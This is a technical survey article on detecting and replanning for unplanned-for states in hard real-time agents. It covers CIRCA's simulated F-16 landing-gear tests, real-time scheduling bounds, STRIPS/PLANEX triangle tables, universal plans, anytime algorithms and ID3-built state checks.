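# Detecting and reacting to unplanned-for states in hard real-time agents

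## States, plans and deadlines

A hard real-time agent is a machine or program that senses its surroundings and acts on them under deadlines it must never miss, because a single late response can be catastrophic. Examples include automated aircraft, nuclear plant controllers and medical monitors. Such an agent usually follows a plan made in advance, which covers only the situations that its designers or a planning program examined. Any other situation is an unplanned-for state. Research concerns how an agent can detect such a state, how long it has to respond, and which responses it can finish in time.

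The problem lies between AI planning and real-time research, which Musliner, Durfee and Shin (1995) contrast in *World modeling for the dynamic construction of real-time control plans*. Planning researchers try to prove that a series of actions leads to a desirable state of the world, while real-time researchers try to prove that a set of actions always meets its deadlines. An agent in a dangerous and changing environment needs both proofs, and each depends on assumptions about that environment.

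A landing-gear fault shows how the two can fail together. *Detecting and Reacting to Unplanned-for World States* (Atkins, Durfee and Shin, 1996) describes a test in which a planning and control system called CIRCA flew a simulated F-16 around a circuit, from take-off to a full stop on the runway. The gear normally stayed down throughout, but in a staged emergency it retracted just after the aircraft began its final approach, the last descent towards the runway. If the aircraft continues, it lands on its belly, which the simulation counts as a crash. The right response is a go-around, which means giving up the landing, flying the circuit again and trying to get the gear down on the way.

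### States, events and failure

A world state assigns a value to every feature in the planner's description of the world. For the F-16, the features included altitude, heading, location, navigation data, the gear (up or down) and nearby traffic (yes or no). Seven features with four values each would give 16,384 states, and every further feature multiplies that number. CIRCA therefore generates only the states reachable from the starting state through changes listed in its model.

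Those changes are either actions or exogenous events. An action is something the agent does, such as commanding the gear down. An exogenous event is a change the agent does not cause, such as the gear retracting or another aircraft crossing the approach path. *The CIRCA Model of Planning and Execution* (Goldman, Musliner and colleagues, 1997) counts such events as part of what makes an environment dynamic. In the model, each change has preconditions (the feature values that must hold before it can happen) and postconditions (the values that hold afterwards). Exogenous events may happen but need not, so a plan for keeping the aircraft safe cannot count on the gear dropping back into place by itself.

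Failure is any state that breaks a safety requirement, and a goal is a state the agent is trying to reach. A modelled change that leads straight to failure unless the agent acts first is called a temporal transition to failure (TTF). Touching down with the gear up is an example. A plan can avoid failure without reaching the goal, or the reverse, as two of the 1996 test runs show. In both, the system could not detect the fault. In one, the planner's model contained no event that could raise the gear, and the aircraft landed on its belly. In the other, the model did contain that event, and the plan avoided a gear-up landing by having the aircraft fly straight ahead until it ran out of fuel and crashed.

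### What a plan covers

Atkins (1999), in *Plan Generation and Hard Real-Time Execution with Application to Safe, Autonomous Flight*, starts from two common meanings of "plan". A plan may be a fixed sequence of actions, which works if nothing outside the agent disturbs the order of events. It may also be a policy, which assigns an action to each state, so the agent must sense its state before acting. Her own definition adds timing to the policy. Each entry is a test-action pair. The test checks the few sensor values that identify the relevant states, and the agent takes the action if the test succeeds. Entries that prevent failure also have timing requirements, and a repeating schedule ensures that the agent runs each of these entries often enough. For landing gear, the test might be "on final approach and gear up", and the action "go around".

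Such a plan can be correct in every entry and still contain no action for when the gear retracts. Suppose the model includes the fact that a gear-up landing is fatal and the command that lowers the gear, but no event that raises it. The planner then never generates a state with the gear up, so it never assigns an action to one. Atkins and colleagues tested exactly this case, and they sort the ways a plan can fall short into several classes.

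Designers also leave details out of models on purpose. *Acting, Planning, and Learning, Using Hierarchical Operational Models* (Patra, 2020) distinguishes descriptive models, which describe abstractly what an action does, from operational models, which an agent needs to carry the action out. The F-16 had a similar division, in which the planner worked with headings and altitudes and a conventional low-level controller computed the actuator commands. This keeps the planner's state space small, but it hides whatever goes wrong below that level unless some feature records it.

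Designers can prepare for some emergencies better than others. Bad weather at the destination is easy to foresee, so a flight system can store a plan for diverting to another airport. Atkins contrasts this with the accident near Sioux City, Iowa, in which engine parts flew off an airliner and severed all its hydraulic lines. The aircraft had redundant backup systems, but nobody had recorded such an event before, and the right response depended on the altitude, bank angle, terrain, fuel and remaining control at that moment, so no practical list of contingencies would have included it.

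The difficulty would remain even with a better model, because planning takes time. A planner's search through possible courses of action grows very quickly with the number of features and events. Musliner and colleagues note that the worst case may take several orders of magnitude longer than the average one, and that some AI methods have no upper limit on their running time. A planner that must stop at some point will leave states unexamined, including some that its model could describe.

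### Hard deadlines

Liu and Layland's 1973 paper, *Scheduling Algorithms for Multiprogramming in a Hard-Real-Time Environment*, called an environment hard real time if the computer must be guaranteed to finish each task within a fixed time after the request for it. In soft real time, a statistical distribution of response times is good enough. Atkins describes the difference using two curves of reward against response time. After the deadline, the soft curve slopes down gradually and the hard one drops sharply. A robot that is late for a meeting with another robot can reschedule it, but it can't reschedule braking for a wall.

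Three quantities describe a repeated task. Its period is the time between requests. Its deadline is the latest time it may finish, which in Liu and Layland's model is the time of the next request. Its worst-case execution time is the longest the work can take, and any guarantee that the task will meet its deadline must use this time, not the average. If an agent checks its gear sensor every 100 ms and each check takes at most 5 ms, the task has a period of 100 ms and a worst-case execution time of 5 ms.

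A fast computer does not guarantee a timely response. An aircraft that begins its final approach five nautical miles out at 150 knots has two minutes to touchdown. If its planner takes a tenth of a second on average but a thousand times longer on its hardest problem, that problem uses up 100 of the 120 seconds and leaves the crew or the autopilot 20 seconds to act. A processor ten times faster would help here, but it would not rule out a harder problem. Atkins adds that search can absorb almost any amount of extra computing power, and that hardware in space or under water is hard to upgrade.

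According to Musliner and colleagues, real-time computing aims to be predictably "fast enough". An agent can also act too soon, committing to a poor course when it had time to work out a better one. Some researchers argue that extensive testing can establish that a fast system meets its deadlines. Atkins accepts this in theory, but objects that the tests would have to cover every possible situation, and nobody can show that they do for an agent that may meet unplanned-for states. She uses the term "coincidentally real-time" for systems that have merely been quick enough so far.

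Many robots can easily avoid a deadline by stopping. The mobile robot that Musliner and colleagues describe changes plans only when it is standing still in a safe place, so it has no hard deadline for building the next plan. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent option. It can fly a holding pattern, which may gain it a good deal of time, but it burns fuel and its situation can get worse in the meantime. On final approach it has even less room to delay, because it keeps getting closer to the ground.

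### What one processor can guarantee

Whether a set of tasks can meet all its deadlines is partly a matter of arithmetic. Write C for a task's worst-case execution time and T for its period. The task then needs a share C/T of the processor, and the utilisation of m tasks is the sum of their shares:

U = C₁/T₁ + C₂/T₂ + … + Cₘ/Tₘ

If U is above 1, the tasks need more processor time than is available, so no ordering of the work can meet every deadline. Liu and Layland proved that a single processor can meet every deadline at any U up to 1 if it always runs the waiting task whose deadline is nearest, interrupting another if necessary. This rule is now known as earliest-deadline-first. The proof is by contradiction. If a task missed its deadline, there would have to be a stretch of time, ending at that deadline, in which the processor was never idle and worked only on requests due by the end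 of the stretch. Those requests would have needed more time than the stretch contained, which can happen only if U is above 1.

Many computers use a simpler rule, in which each task always keeps the same priority. Liu and Layland showed that the best such assignment gives higher priority to tasks with shorter periods. The worst case for any task is when all the higher-priority tasks make their requests at the same time as it does, so a designer needs to check only that case for each task. The guaranteed limit is lower under this rule, at m(2^(1/m) − 1) for m tasks. It is about 0.83 for two tasks and 0.78 for three, and it falls towards the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, as the number of tasks grows. A set of tasks above the limit may still fit, but only sets below it are guaranteed to.

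An illustrative aircraft computer might run three checks on the approach and have a fourth waiting for a place:

| Check | Worst-case execution time | Period | Share of processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude and heading | 10 ms | 50 ms | 20% |
| Traffic | 20 ms | 100 ms | 20% |
| Navigation | 30 ms | 120 ms | 25% |
| Unexpected states (proposed) | 40 ms | 100 ms | 40% |

The first three checks take 65 per cent of the processor's time and can be scheduled under either rule. Adding the fourth raises the total to 105 per cent. Over 600 ms, a multiple of all their periods, the four checks would need 630 ms of work, so no schedule can meet every deadline.

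Cutting the fourth check to 30 ms brings the total down to 95 per cent. That is well above the fixed-priority limit for four tasks, about 76 per cent, but these tasks still fit, because if all four requests arrive at once, the navigation check, which has the lowest priority, finishes after 100 ms, 20 ms before its deadline. Alternatively, the designer could keep the 40 ms check and run it every 120 ms. The total is then just over 98 per cent, and these tasks can meet their deadlines only under earliest-deadline-first scheduling, not under fixed priorities.

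Looking for surprises competes with acting for time. Atkins and colleagues start from the premise that an agent with limited sensing and computing power will not notice an unexpected event unless it has an explicit task of looking for one, and that this task needs a place in the schedule. Acting can also displace preparation for unlikely events. In one of their test cases, the action that lowers the gear took too long to fit beside the other approach tasks, so the planner dropped the improbable gear failure from the plan.

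Later designs have the agent do this accounting as part of its reasoning. In *Real-Time BDI Agents*, Traldi, Bruschetti and colleagues (2022) give each of the agent's goals a deadline and a priority. The agent checks that its processor has the capacity for a plan before starting it, and reconsiders if it doesn't. The researchers tested the design in a video game about collecting resources, where a missed deadline injures nobody. The test shows that the mechanism runs, but it is little evidence of how well it would work in an aircraft.

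All of these guarantees depend on a known list of tasks with known timings. Liu and Layland say that perhaps their least defensible assumptions are that requests arrive at regular intervals and that run times are constant. Where these assumptions fail, a designer can plan for the shortest interval and the longest run time, but this may waste much of the processor's capacity. Their model also lets failure-recovery routines displace the regular tasks while they run, and assumes that these routines have no hard deadlines of their own. This assumption matters more for an agent in trouble, because an aircraft on final approach with its gear up, for example, has a hard deadline for recovery.

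Periodic checking adds a delay as well. If the gear retracts just after a check has read the sensor, the computer does not detect it until the next check. Musliner and colleagues put the longest delay between a change and the completed response at one period plus the worst-case execution time of the check and its action. For a 40 ms task that starts every 100 ms, this is 140 ms, assuming evenly spaced starts. Liu and Layland's deadlines allow a task to run at the start of one period and the end of the next, so the delay can approach two full periods.

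In the flight tests that Atkins reports, single test-action pairs took a tenth of a second or more, so a cycle through a dozen of them lasted over a second. A tenth of a second hardly matters to an aircraft two minutes from the runway, but another aircraft on a collision course may leave only a few seconds to react. Checking more often shortens the delay but uses proportionally more processor time. A 40 ms check uses 40 per cent of the processor if it runs every 100 ms, and 80 per cent if it runs every 50 ms.

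## Monitored plans and universal plans, 1972–1989

The earliest research on plans that stop fitting the world involved a robot with no deadlines. From 1966 to 1972, the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) worked on a mobile robot called Shakey. According to Nilsson's report *Shakey the Robot*, it had a limited ability to perceive and model its surroundings. It used touch sensors, a television camera and a push bar to move boxes around a set of seven rooms with eight doors.

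Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, list several ways a sound plan could go wrong on such a robot, including actions that don't do what they should, inaccurate sensor data and small mechanical errors. Making a new plan after every step would deal with many of these problems, but they judged it too inefficient. They relied instead on execution monitoring, in which a program called PLANEX compared what the robot observed as it acted with what the plan needed or predicted. Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, had described the first version of PLANEX, which already carried out only the part of a plan that the task still required.

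### Triangle tables

A planner called STRIPS produced Shakey's plans. STRIPS describes each action by its preconditions and the facts it adds and deletes. A finished plan is a sequence of actions. PLANEX also needs the reason for each action, which a triangle table stores.

Take an illustrative world with two rooms, one door between them and one box. The robot starts in room 1, the box is in room 2 and the door is closed. The goal is to have the box in room 1, and the plan has three actions:

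1. Open the door. The robot must be in a room beside the door, and the door must be closed.
2. Go through the door to room 2. The robot must be in room 1, and the door must be open.
3. Push the box through the door to room 1. The robot and the box must both be in room 2, and the door must be open.

The table has a row and a column for each action, an extra column on the left for facts from the starting state, and an extra row at the bottom for the goal. The top cell of an action's column contains the facts that the action adds, and each cell below contains those that remain after the next action. In each row, the left-hand column contains any starting facts that the row's action needs and that no earlier action has deleted. A dagger marks each fact that the row's action, or the goal, depends on.

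| Row | 0: starting facts | 1: open door | 2: go to room 2 | 3: push box to room 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: open door | robot in room 1†, door closed† | | | |
| 2: go to room 2 | robot in room 1† | door open† | | |
| 3: push box to room 1 | box in room 2† | door open† | robot in room 2† | |
| 4: goal | | door open | | box in room 1†, robot in room 1 |

A kernel is a rectangle of cells that has a given row as its top edge and includes the bottom left-hand cell. Kernel 3, for example, takes in rows 3 and 4 and columns 0 to 2. Its marked facts are those that the rest of the plan needs and does not supply for itself. If they are all true, the robot can start at action 3 and expect to reach the goal. The four kernels come to this:

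| Kernel | Facts that must be true | What PLANEX does |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | box in room 1 | stops, because the goal holds |
| 3 | robot in room 2, door open, box in room 2 | pushes the box |
| 2 | robot in room 1, door open, box in room 2 | goes to room 2 |
| 1 | robot in room 1, door closed, box in room 2 | opens the door |

Fritz (2005) observes in the survey *Execution Monitoring* that a kernel is what planners call the regression of the goal. Regression works backwards from the goal through the actions, removing the facts each action adds and inserting the facts it needs. Regressing "box in room 1" through the push gives kernel 3, and regressing that through action 2 gives kernel 2. Later condition-based monitors compute what to watch in much the same way.

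PLANEX tests the highest kernel first and works back until it finds one that is true. It carries out the matching action, then searches again from the top. If somebody has already opened the door, kernel 2 is true at the start and the robot skips action 1. If the robot loses the box in the doorway and arrives in room 1 without it, kernel 2 is true again, so the robot goes back and retries the push. Overlap between kernels shortens the search. The cell containing "box in room 2" belongs to kernels 1, 2 and 3, so a single false result there rules out all three.

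PLANEX could also change the objects in a plan, because it worked from a generalised version with variables in place of particular doors and rooms. In one experiment the robot was crossing a second room on its way to a third when it found a box blocking the door. PLANEX found other values for the plan's variables and sent the robot through a fourth room instead, without calling STRIPS.

Sometimes no kernel is true. Suppose the door swings shut after the robot has entered room 2. Kernels 1 and 2 require the robot to be in room 1, kernel 3 requires the door to be open, and kernel 4 requires the box to have been moved. PLANEX then has to call STRIPS for a new plan, although opening the door from room 2 would make kernel 3 true again. Fikes and colleagues remark that a short sequence of such actions is typically enough.

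STRIPS was slow to find even short plans. In Fikes and colleagues' tests, it took 3 minutes 5 seconds to produce and generalise a plan of four actions, and 14 minutes 9 seconds for one of seven. Reusing earlier plans cut the longer time to 4 minutes 37 seconds, but a harder problem still took over nine minutes. The F-16 in the previous section would have reached the runway before the fastest of these runs finished. A faster computer would shorten the search but would not set a maximum on how long it could take.

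PLANEX's monitoring also has no deadline, because it uses a general theorem prover to look for a true kernel between actions, and the design does not limit how long an action or a proof may take. PLANEX monitors only the facts on which the plan depends. If something dangerous happens while those facts remain true, it continues the plan, because the table cannot represent a transition to failure.

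The robot can be sure that the remaining actions will reach the goal, provided that it reads the current state accurately and its model correctly describes what each action does. Fritz points out that if an action never has its modelled effect, PLANEX may repeat it forever. Fikes and colleagues knew of such actions and suggested correcting the model or rewriting the action, but they offered no algorithm for doing so.

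### A plan for every state

*Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (Schoppers, 1987) proposed removing the gaps between kernels. A single universal plan represents every ordinary plan for reaching a goal, and the environment's behaviour determines which part the robot carries out. Schoppers meant it to cope even with sabotage. In his example, as Ginsberg later retold it, a baby wanders among the robot's blocks, knocking some over and moving others.

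The planner builds such a plan backwards from the goal. It finds the actions that would achieve the goal, then the actions that would make those possible, and continues until no further action can contribute. The result is a decision tree. In the two-room world, the robot first checks whether the box is in room 1, and stops if it is. Otherwise it checks the door and opens it if it is closed. Once the door is open, the robot pushes the box if the robot is already in room 2, and goes to room 2 if not.

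This world has three two-valued features (the robot's room, the box's room and the door), so it has eight states. The four kernels cover seven of them. The decision tree also covers the eighth, in which the door has shut with the robot and the box in room 2. Covering this last state takes almost no extra effort because the world is so small.

In *Universal Planning* (1989), Ginsberg argued that universal plans become impractical in larger worlds. He defined a universal plan as any function that assigns to each possible situation an action the agent can carry out immediately. With *n* independent yes-or-no sensors, there are 2ⁿ situations. If the agent can take any combination of *a* possible actions, it has 2^a choices in each situation, so there are (2^a)^(2^n) different universal plans.

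He then counted the electronic circuits that could store them. A circuit with g logic gates has 16 possible types for each gate. It has 2g + a inputs to connect, two for each gate and one for each action, and every input takes its signal from one of the g gates or n sensors. That allows at most 16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a) circuits. Giving every plan its own circuit requires at least as many circuits as plans, so g has to grow exponentially with n. Ginsberg put the growth at the order of 2ⁿ. For a single yes-or-no decision (a = 1), the two counts balance at the following sizes, which are somewhat smaller than 2ⁿ but grow nearly as fast:

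| Yes-or-no features | Situations | Gates needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | about 60 |
| 14 | 16,384 | about 710 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 31,000 |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | about 20 million |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | about 15 billion |

The row for 14 features corresponds to the earlier example of seven aircraft features with four values each. Approximate actions don't help much, because the figures cover the simplest case, in which the circuit decides only whether to act.

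The argument is weak because it concerns the typical function among all conceivable ones. Most of those functions assign actions to situations without any pattern, and a useful plan may be much smaller. Ginsberg accepted this possibility but said Schoppers had not yet shown that real planning problems were of this kind. His test case was stacking nine blocks to spell "fruitcake", which involves more than 9! (362,880) situations. Nilsson had already built a universal plan for it, but with special sensors, one of which reported how much of the word was finished. Ginsberg objected that such sensors do much of the planning.

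*AI Magazine* Vol. 10 No. 4 (1989) published his article with two replies and his rejoinder. One reply, *Penguins Can Make Cake* (Chapman, 1989), described Blockhead, a program that solves the fruitcake problem efficiently, and concluded that planning and universal plans are both intractable because of the way they represent the world. Schoppers wrote the other reply. According to *Towards Efficient Universal Planning* (Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström, 2000), his general defence was that real planning problems have structure that a plan can exploit. Blockhead shows that a compact solution can exist when there are many situations, but it doesn't give a designer a way to know in advance whether a new problem has one.

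Later theory supported Ginsberg's general point. Jonsson and colleagues proved that universal plans whose size and running time grow only polynomially with the problem cannot be complete, even in the weakest of three senses they define, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. An earlier paper by Jonsson and Bäckström, *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, shows that dropping either limit makes the problem trivial. A complete table answers quickly but takes too much space, while a short program that runs a full planner in every state may take too long. An agent with hard deadlines and limited memory needs both limits.

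Ginsberg did not object to preparing for likely events, or even for "vaguely likely ones". He accepted that approximate universal plans suit activities such as walking or playing a video game, and that an agent could use a table in which some entries tell it to call a planner. The difficulty is knowing when to call it. He argued that an agent with an incomplete table could recognise the situations it handled badly only if the table labelled them. Those labels would also take up space. CIRCA later reduced the number of states to consider by searching only reachable ones.

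A universal plan can give a good bound on the time taken to choose an action. A decision tree over 20 yes-or-no features needs at most 20 tests, each with a worst-case execution time that an engineer can measure or calculate. But Ginsberg's definition does not specify how long actions take or how soon a failure will occur, so a quick choice may still come too late. The plan covers every combination of the features in its model, but it omits a severed hydraulic line unless some feature represents it.

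### Stored procedures and interruptible reasoning

The Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which SRI developed during the 1980s, uses procedures that people wrote in advance. *Reactive Reasoning and Planning* (Georgeff and Lansky, 1987) describes its use on a mobile robot, where it kept explicit records of the robot's beliefs, its goals and the plans it was committed to. Schoppers worked with Georgeff and Lansky on the same robot (Georgeff, Lansky and Schoppers, 1987, *Reasoning and Planning In Dynamic Domains*).

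Each procedure specifies the goal it serves and the situations it suits. A central program, the interpreter, updates the robot's beliefs, chooses a goal and picks a procedure that fits. The robot can begin with a partial plan and choose procedures for later steps when it reaches them. If a new fact makes another procedure more urgent, the interpreter can switch to it.

A larger application monitored the thrusters that control the space shuttle's orientation. Shuttle mission controllers wrote more than 100 thruster procedures for it. The system also had over 25 procedures for managing those procedures and over 1,000 facts about the thrusters. Its developers tested it on a simulator.

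The designers wanted guaranteed reaction and response times. Looking up a procedure avoids the open-ended search that made STRIPS slow, and the lookup time can be bounded if the number of procedures and the rate at which facts change are bounded. This limits the time to start a response, but guaranteeing that it finishes by a deadline also requires worst-case times for the chosen procedure, every procedure it calls and the physical actions involved. The general design does not supply these times. It also has no specific procedure for a fault that no controller foresaw.

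Some situations still require an agent to reason on the spot, and it may not know how long it will have. *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988) introduced the term "anytime algorithm" for a procedure that can stop at any moment and return some answer, with answers that improve predictably the longer it runs. The procedure must also suspend and resume with little overhead. A planner such as STRIPS, by contrast, produces no plan until it finishes.

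Their example is a robot beside a conveyor belt. Objects appear from behind a partition at irregular intervals, and the robot must classify each one before it reaches the end of the belt. The longer the robot studies an image, the more likely it is to be right. A performance profile plots this relation as the answer's value against computing time. Many such curves rise steeply and then flatten.

When several objects are on the belt, the robot has to divide its computing time between them. Dean and Boddy's algorithm works backwards from the last deadline and gives each slice of time to the object whose answer would gain most from it. Suppose object A reaches the end of the belt in two seconds and object B in three. For either object, the chance of a correct answer is 50 per cent after one second's work, 75 per cent after two and 87.5 per cent after three. A correct answer is worth one point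 for A and three for B. The algorithm gives the third second to B, because A's deadline has passed by then. It also gives B one of the first two seconds, which adds 0.75 points, compared with 0.5 if spent on A. The remaining second goes to A, where it adds 0.5 points, compared with 0.375 for B. The expected total is 2.75 points, compared with 2.25 if the robot works on A until its deadline and then turns to B.

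The timing guarantee ensures that an answer will be available whenever the deadline comes, but not that the answer will be good enough. If the robot has had no time to plan, the answer may be to do nothing. That could be acceptable for a misplaced parcel, but when an aircraft is approaching to land with its gear up, an unfinished plan that leaves it descending is a failure even if it is delivered on time.

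Dean and Boddy acknowledge that their analysis assumes a robot that can predict each event and when it will happen, and that has a separate decision procedure for each type of event. These assumptions are hard to meet in an unplanned-for state. They also assume at first that carrying out a reaction takes no time. If every reaction takes the same time, the agent stops thinking that much earlier. Reactions of different lengths are harder to handle, because the deadline for thinking moves whenever the preferred answer changes. For example, an aircraft's planner may discover a better but slower manoeuvre after the time to begin it has passed. Dean and Boddy warn that the general problem can become arbitrarily complex.

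## Detecting states a plan does not cover, 1996–1997

CIRCA, the system that flew the simulated F-16, schedules protective actions only for the states that its planner examined. Its guarantee of safety therefore covers only those states, and an aircraft can leave them without the system detecting it. In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Atkins, Durfee and Shin (1996) outlined in one page how a system could determine that it was unprepared for its current state. Atkins and colleagues described the method and its tests more fully in two 1996 versions of *Detecting and Reacting to Unplanned-for World States*, one for a workshop and one for a symposium, and followed these with a conference paper of the same title in 1997.

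The premise that an agent must schedule explicit checks to notice that it has left its plan follows from CIRCA's design. One subsystem builds and schedules plans, and another runs the finished plan as a repeating cycle of test-action pairs. In normal operation, the second subsystem sends back only routine signals that the link is working, so the planner has little information about the world until the aircraft reaches a goal. The tests in the plan don't help much either. If the landing gear is down in every state the planner examined, no test needs to read the gear sensor.

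An agent could instead read all its sensors at every step and look up the complete state in a table, where a missing entry would reveal a gap in the plan. Atkins rejects this kind of policy for hard real-time use because nobody can guarantee that reading every sensor and searching the table will finish in time.

### Seven kinds of state

Atkins and colleagues classify states by what the planner's model contains and what the planner did with it. The landing gear can illustrate every class:

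| Class | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Handled | The planner examined the state, and the plan prevents failure and can reach the goal | On final approach with the gear down |
| Dead-end by necessity | The planner examined the state and made it safe, but no available action leads to the goal | Gear up, with no command in the model to lower it, so the plan holds altitude |
| Dead-end by choice | The planner examined the state and made it safe, but left out the actions that lead to the goal | Gear up, with a command available to lower it, but the plan only holds altitude |
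| Removed | The planner could reach the state in its model, but dropped it as improbable to relieve the schedule | Gear up, where retraction is rare and lowering the gear takes a long time |
| Imminent-failure | The model makes the state unreachable, but one modelled change leads from it to failure | Gear up on approach, with no event in the model that raises it |
| Other modelled | The model can describe the state, but it fits none of the classes above | Gear up far from the runway, with no event in the model that raises it |
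| Unmodelled | The model lacks the features or values to describe the state | Gear down but not locked, when the model has only "up" and "down" |

The same mechanical fault can put the aircraft in any of several classes of state, depending on the model and the plan. The aircraft must remain in handled or dead-end states to stay safe, and in handled states to be sure of reaching its goal.

Atkins gives two airline examples of dead-end states. In the first, an arriving aircraft finds another one at its gate. This is a dead-end state by necessity, because none of the arriving aircraft's actions will clear the gate. In the second, an aircraft has a plan to land at the nearest airport whenever it meets bad weather. This is a dead-end state by choice, because a more complex plan might have taken the aircraft safely around the weather to its destination. CIRCA's planner readily produces such states.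 According to Atkins and Durfee (1996), in *Building a Plan with Real-Time Execution Guarantees*, the planner needs only one path to the goal, provided it has also prevented every failure the agent could reach. Extra paths would mean more actions to schedule.

Removed states result from an overloaded schedule. Each exogenous event in the model has a probability that depends on how long its preconditions have been true. If the scheduler cannot fit all the necessary actions, the planner drops the least probable events and tries again. This removes every state the agent could reach only through those events, along with the actions that guarded against failure there. If the plan still does not fit when only fairly probable events remain, the planner gives up and the previous plan keeps running.

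Atkins and Durfee describe this as relaxing a 100 per cent guarantee of safety to, for example, 99.99 per cent. An actual figure would depend on probabilities that the user must supply for every event. They call supplying these "a daunting task", because the probability functions must allow for events that affect one another's chances. They add that cycles in the model, such as a holding pattern, may make the calculated probabilities significantly inaccurate.

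If an agent enters an imminent-failure state, its model is wrong or incomplete, unless the planner deliberately ignored that state (a state can belong to both the removed and imminent-failure classes). Atkins's example is an aircraft that relies on air traffic control to keep other aircraft away. Its model includes no event that would put another aircraft on a collision course, but does specify that a collision is fatal.

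CIRCA checks for dead-end, removed and imminent-failure states, but not for the other modelled states. Atkins and colleagues expect an agent in one of those other states to drift back into a planned-for state, move into an imminent-failure state and trigger a check there, or remain safe forever without reaching its goal.

The method cannot detect unmodelled states, because CIRCA has no algorithm for discovering new features. In an accident like the one near Sioux City, if CIRCA's model of the aircraft had no feature for hydraulics, it could respond only after the damage had pushed some modelled feature, such as altitude, into a listed state. The method also excludes modelled states that lead to failure through a change that the model omits.

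### Listing the states

After building its normal plan, the planner makes a separate list for each of the three classes. To find dead-end states, it follows the plan's links from each planned-for state and adds the state to the dead-end list if no path reaches the goal.

To find removed states, the planner repeats its search from every planned-for state, this time including improbable events. It allows only the actions in the finished plan and uses their shortened tests to determine which ones the agent would take in each new state. A test designed for planned-for states may also succeed in a removed state, so the agent may take an unintended action there. The list consists of the states found by this search that the normal plan does not cover.

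Atkins revised this procedure in 1999 to start the search from the states the planner had set aside as too improbable. She implemented a simpler version that listed only those states, without their successors. She warns that this version may miss a deviation, because the agent may move on to a later state before the next check.

To identify imminent-failure states, the planner takes the preconditions of each temporal transition to failure, lists every complete state that satisfies them, and removes the states that the plan already covers. Without this last step, the check would raise false alarms, because an aircraft may pass through dangerous states for which its plan already includes a timely action.

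Only the imminent-failure list can expose a gap in the model. The model does not need to include how the landing gear might come up, only that landing with it up is fatal. Shakey's monitor, PLANEX, had nothing comparable.

### Turning a list into a sensor test

Comparing the sensor readings with every state on a long list would take too much of each cycle, so the planner passes each list to ID3, Quinlan's 1986 algorithm for building decision trees from examples. The states to detect are the positive examples, and planned-for states are the negative ones. For the dead-end check, the negative examples are only the planned-for states from which the plan can reach the goal. ID3 then looks for a short series of feature tests that separates the two groups.

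ID3 measures how mixed a group of examples is by its entropy. If a proportion p is positive and a proportion q is negative, the entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − q log₂ q

The entropy is 0 if all the examples are of one kind and 1 if there are equal numbers of each. For each feature, ID3 splits the examples by that feature and calculates the average entropy of the resulting groups, weighted by their size. It chooses the feature that reduces the entropy most. This reduction is called the information gain. ID3 then repeats the process within each group until every group contains only one kind of example.

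Take an illustrative aircraft that may have its gear up or down on the downwind leg, where it flies parallel to the runway before turning back to land. Unlike the simulated F-16, it lowers its gear before the final approach. Its model contains no event that raises the gear on approach, and other traffic appears only on the final approach, where the plan deals with it. ID3 receives six states:

| Leg | Gear | Traffic | List |
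|---|---|---|---|
| Downwind | Up | No | Planned-for |
| Downwind | Down | No | Planned-for |
| Final | Down | No | Planned-for |
| Final | Down | Yes | Planned-for |
| Final | Up | No | Imminent-failure |
| Final | Up | Yes | Imminent-failure |

Two of the six examples are positive, so the entropy is 0.918. The three gear-down states are all negative and have an entropy of 0. The three gear-up states include two positives and one negative, with an entropy of 0.918. Splitting by gear therefore gives a weighted average entropy of 0.459, a gain of 0.459. Splitting by leg would gain 0.252 and splitting by traffic 0.044, so ID3 tests the gear first. Among the gear-up states, the leg then separates the positive examples from the negative one. The finished check is "gear up and on final approach", which does not use the traffic sensor.

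The F-16's check could be even shorter. When its model had no event that raised the gear, the gear was down in every planned-for state, so the single test "gear up" separated the lists.

The table omits two possible states, both with traffic on the downwind leg. They are unreachable in the model, and no modelled change leads directly from either to failure. ID3 has no examples of such states, so whether a check succeeds in one depends on which features it happens to choose. In this example, the check fails in both states.

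ID3 chooses one feature at a time, so it may not find the shortest possible test. Its basic information gain measure also does not account for how long each sensor takes to read, although the schedule has to allow for that time.

The method partly answers Ginsberg's objection that labels for badly handled situations would take up space. If the listed states share a pattern, such as the gear being up, a decision tree can compress their labels into a few tests. But the planner still has to generate the full list before ID3 can build the tree.

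That list can be enormous. Suppose a transition to failure depends on two of seven features, and each feature has four values. The other five features can take any value, so 4⁵, or 1,024, complete states satisfy the preconditions. With 20 features, the number rises to 4¹⁸, or about 69 billion. In the symposium version, Atkins and colleagues warn that execution time may be exponential without estimation. They hoped to give ID3 a random sample of states and stop growing its tree when a planning deadline approached.

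Atkins and Durfee (1996), in *Achieving Fully-Automated Aircraft Flight with Limited Resources*, accept that the resulting tests would be approximate and would miss some unplanned-for states, but point out that building exact tests might take more time than the planner had. In 1999 Atkins was still looking for a more efficient replacement for ID3.

A single check for any state outside the planned-for set would cover the other modelled states as well, but it has the same problem. To shorten the check, ID3 would need an example of every state the model can describe, or 16,384 examples for seven features with four values each.

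### Replanning while the aircraft keeps flying

When one of the checks succeeds, the real-time subsystem sends the planner the value of every feature and the class of state it detected. The planner handles this message as an interrupt, as soon as it can. The 1996 program read the class but responded to all three classes the same way.

The planner first chooses a new goal from an ordered list of subgoals in CIRCA's knowledge base. Of the subgoals whose preconditions match the reported state, it selects the one closest to the final goal. It cannot create goals that are not on the list. With the gear up, the aircraft could no longer go directly to a safe landing, so the planner chose the first waypoint of the circuit, from which the aircraft could fly round again.

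The aircraft keeps moving and following the old plan while the planner builds a new one. The planner therefore starts from the reported state and applies every modelled event and all of the old plan's actions to find every state the aircraft could be in when the new plan is ready. It then builds a plan that covers all of these states.

Suppose the gear retracts high on the approach, with no traffic nearby. By the time the planner finishes, the aircraft may have descended, and traffic may have appeared at either altitude. The new plan must cover four starting states: high or low, with or without traffic. A plan for only the reported state could be out of date before the aircraft starts to follow it.

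Even with this calculation, the planner can still finish too late. If the old plan continues the descent, the possible states eventually include touchdown with the gear up, and no new plan can recover from that. A larger set of starting states also gives the planner more work when time is shortest.

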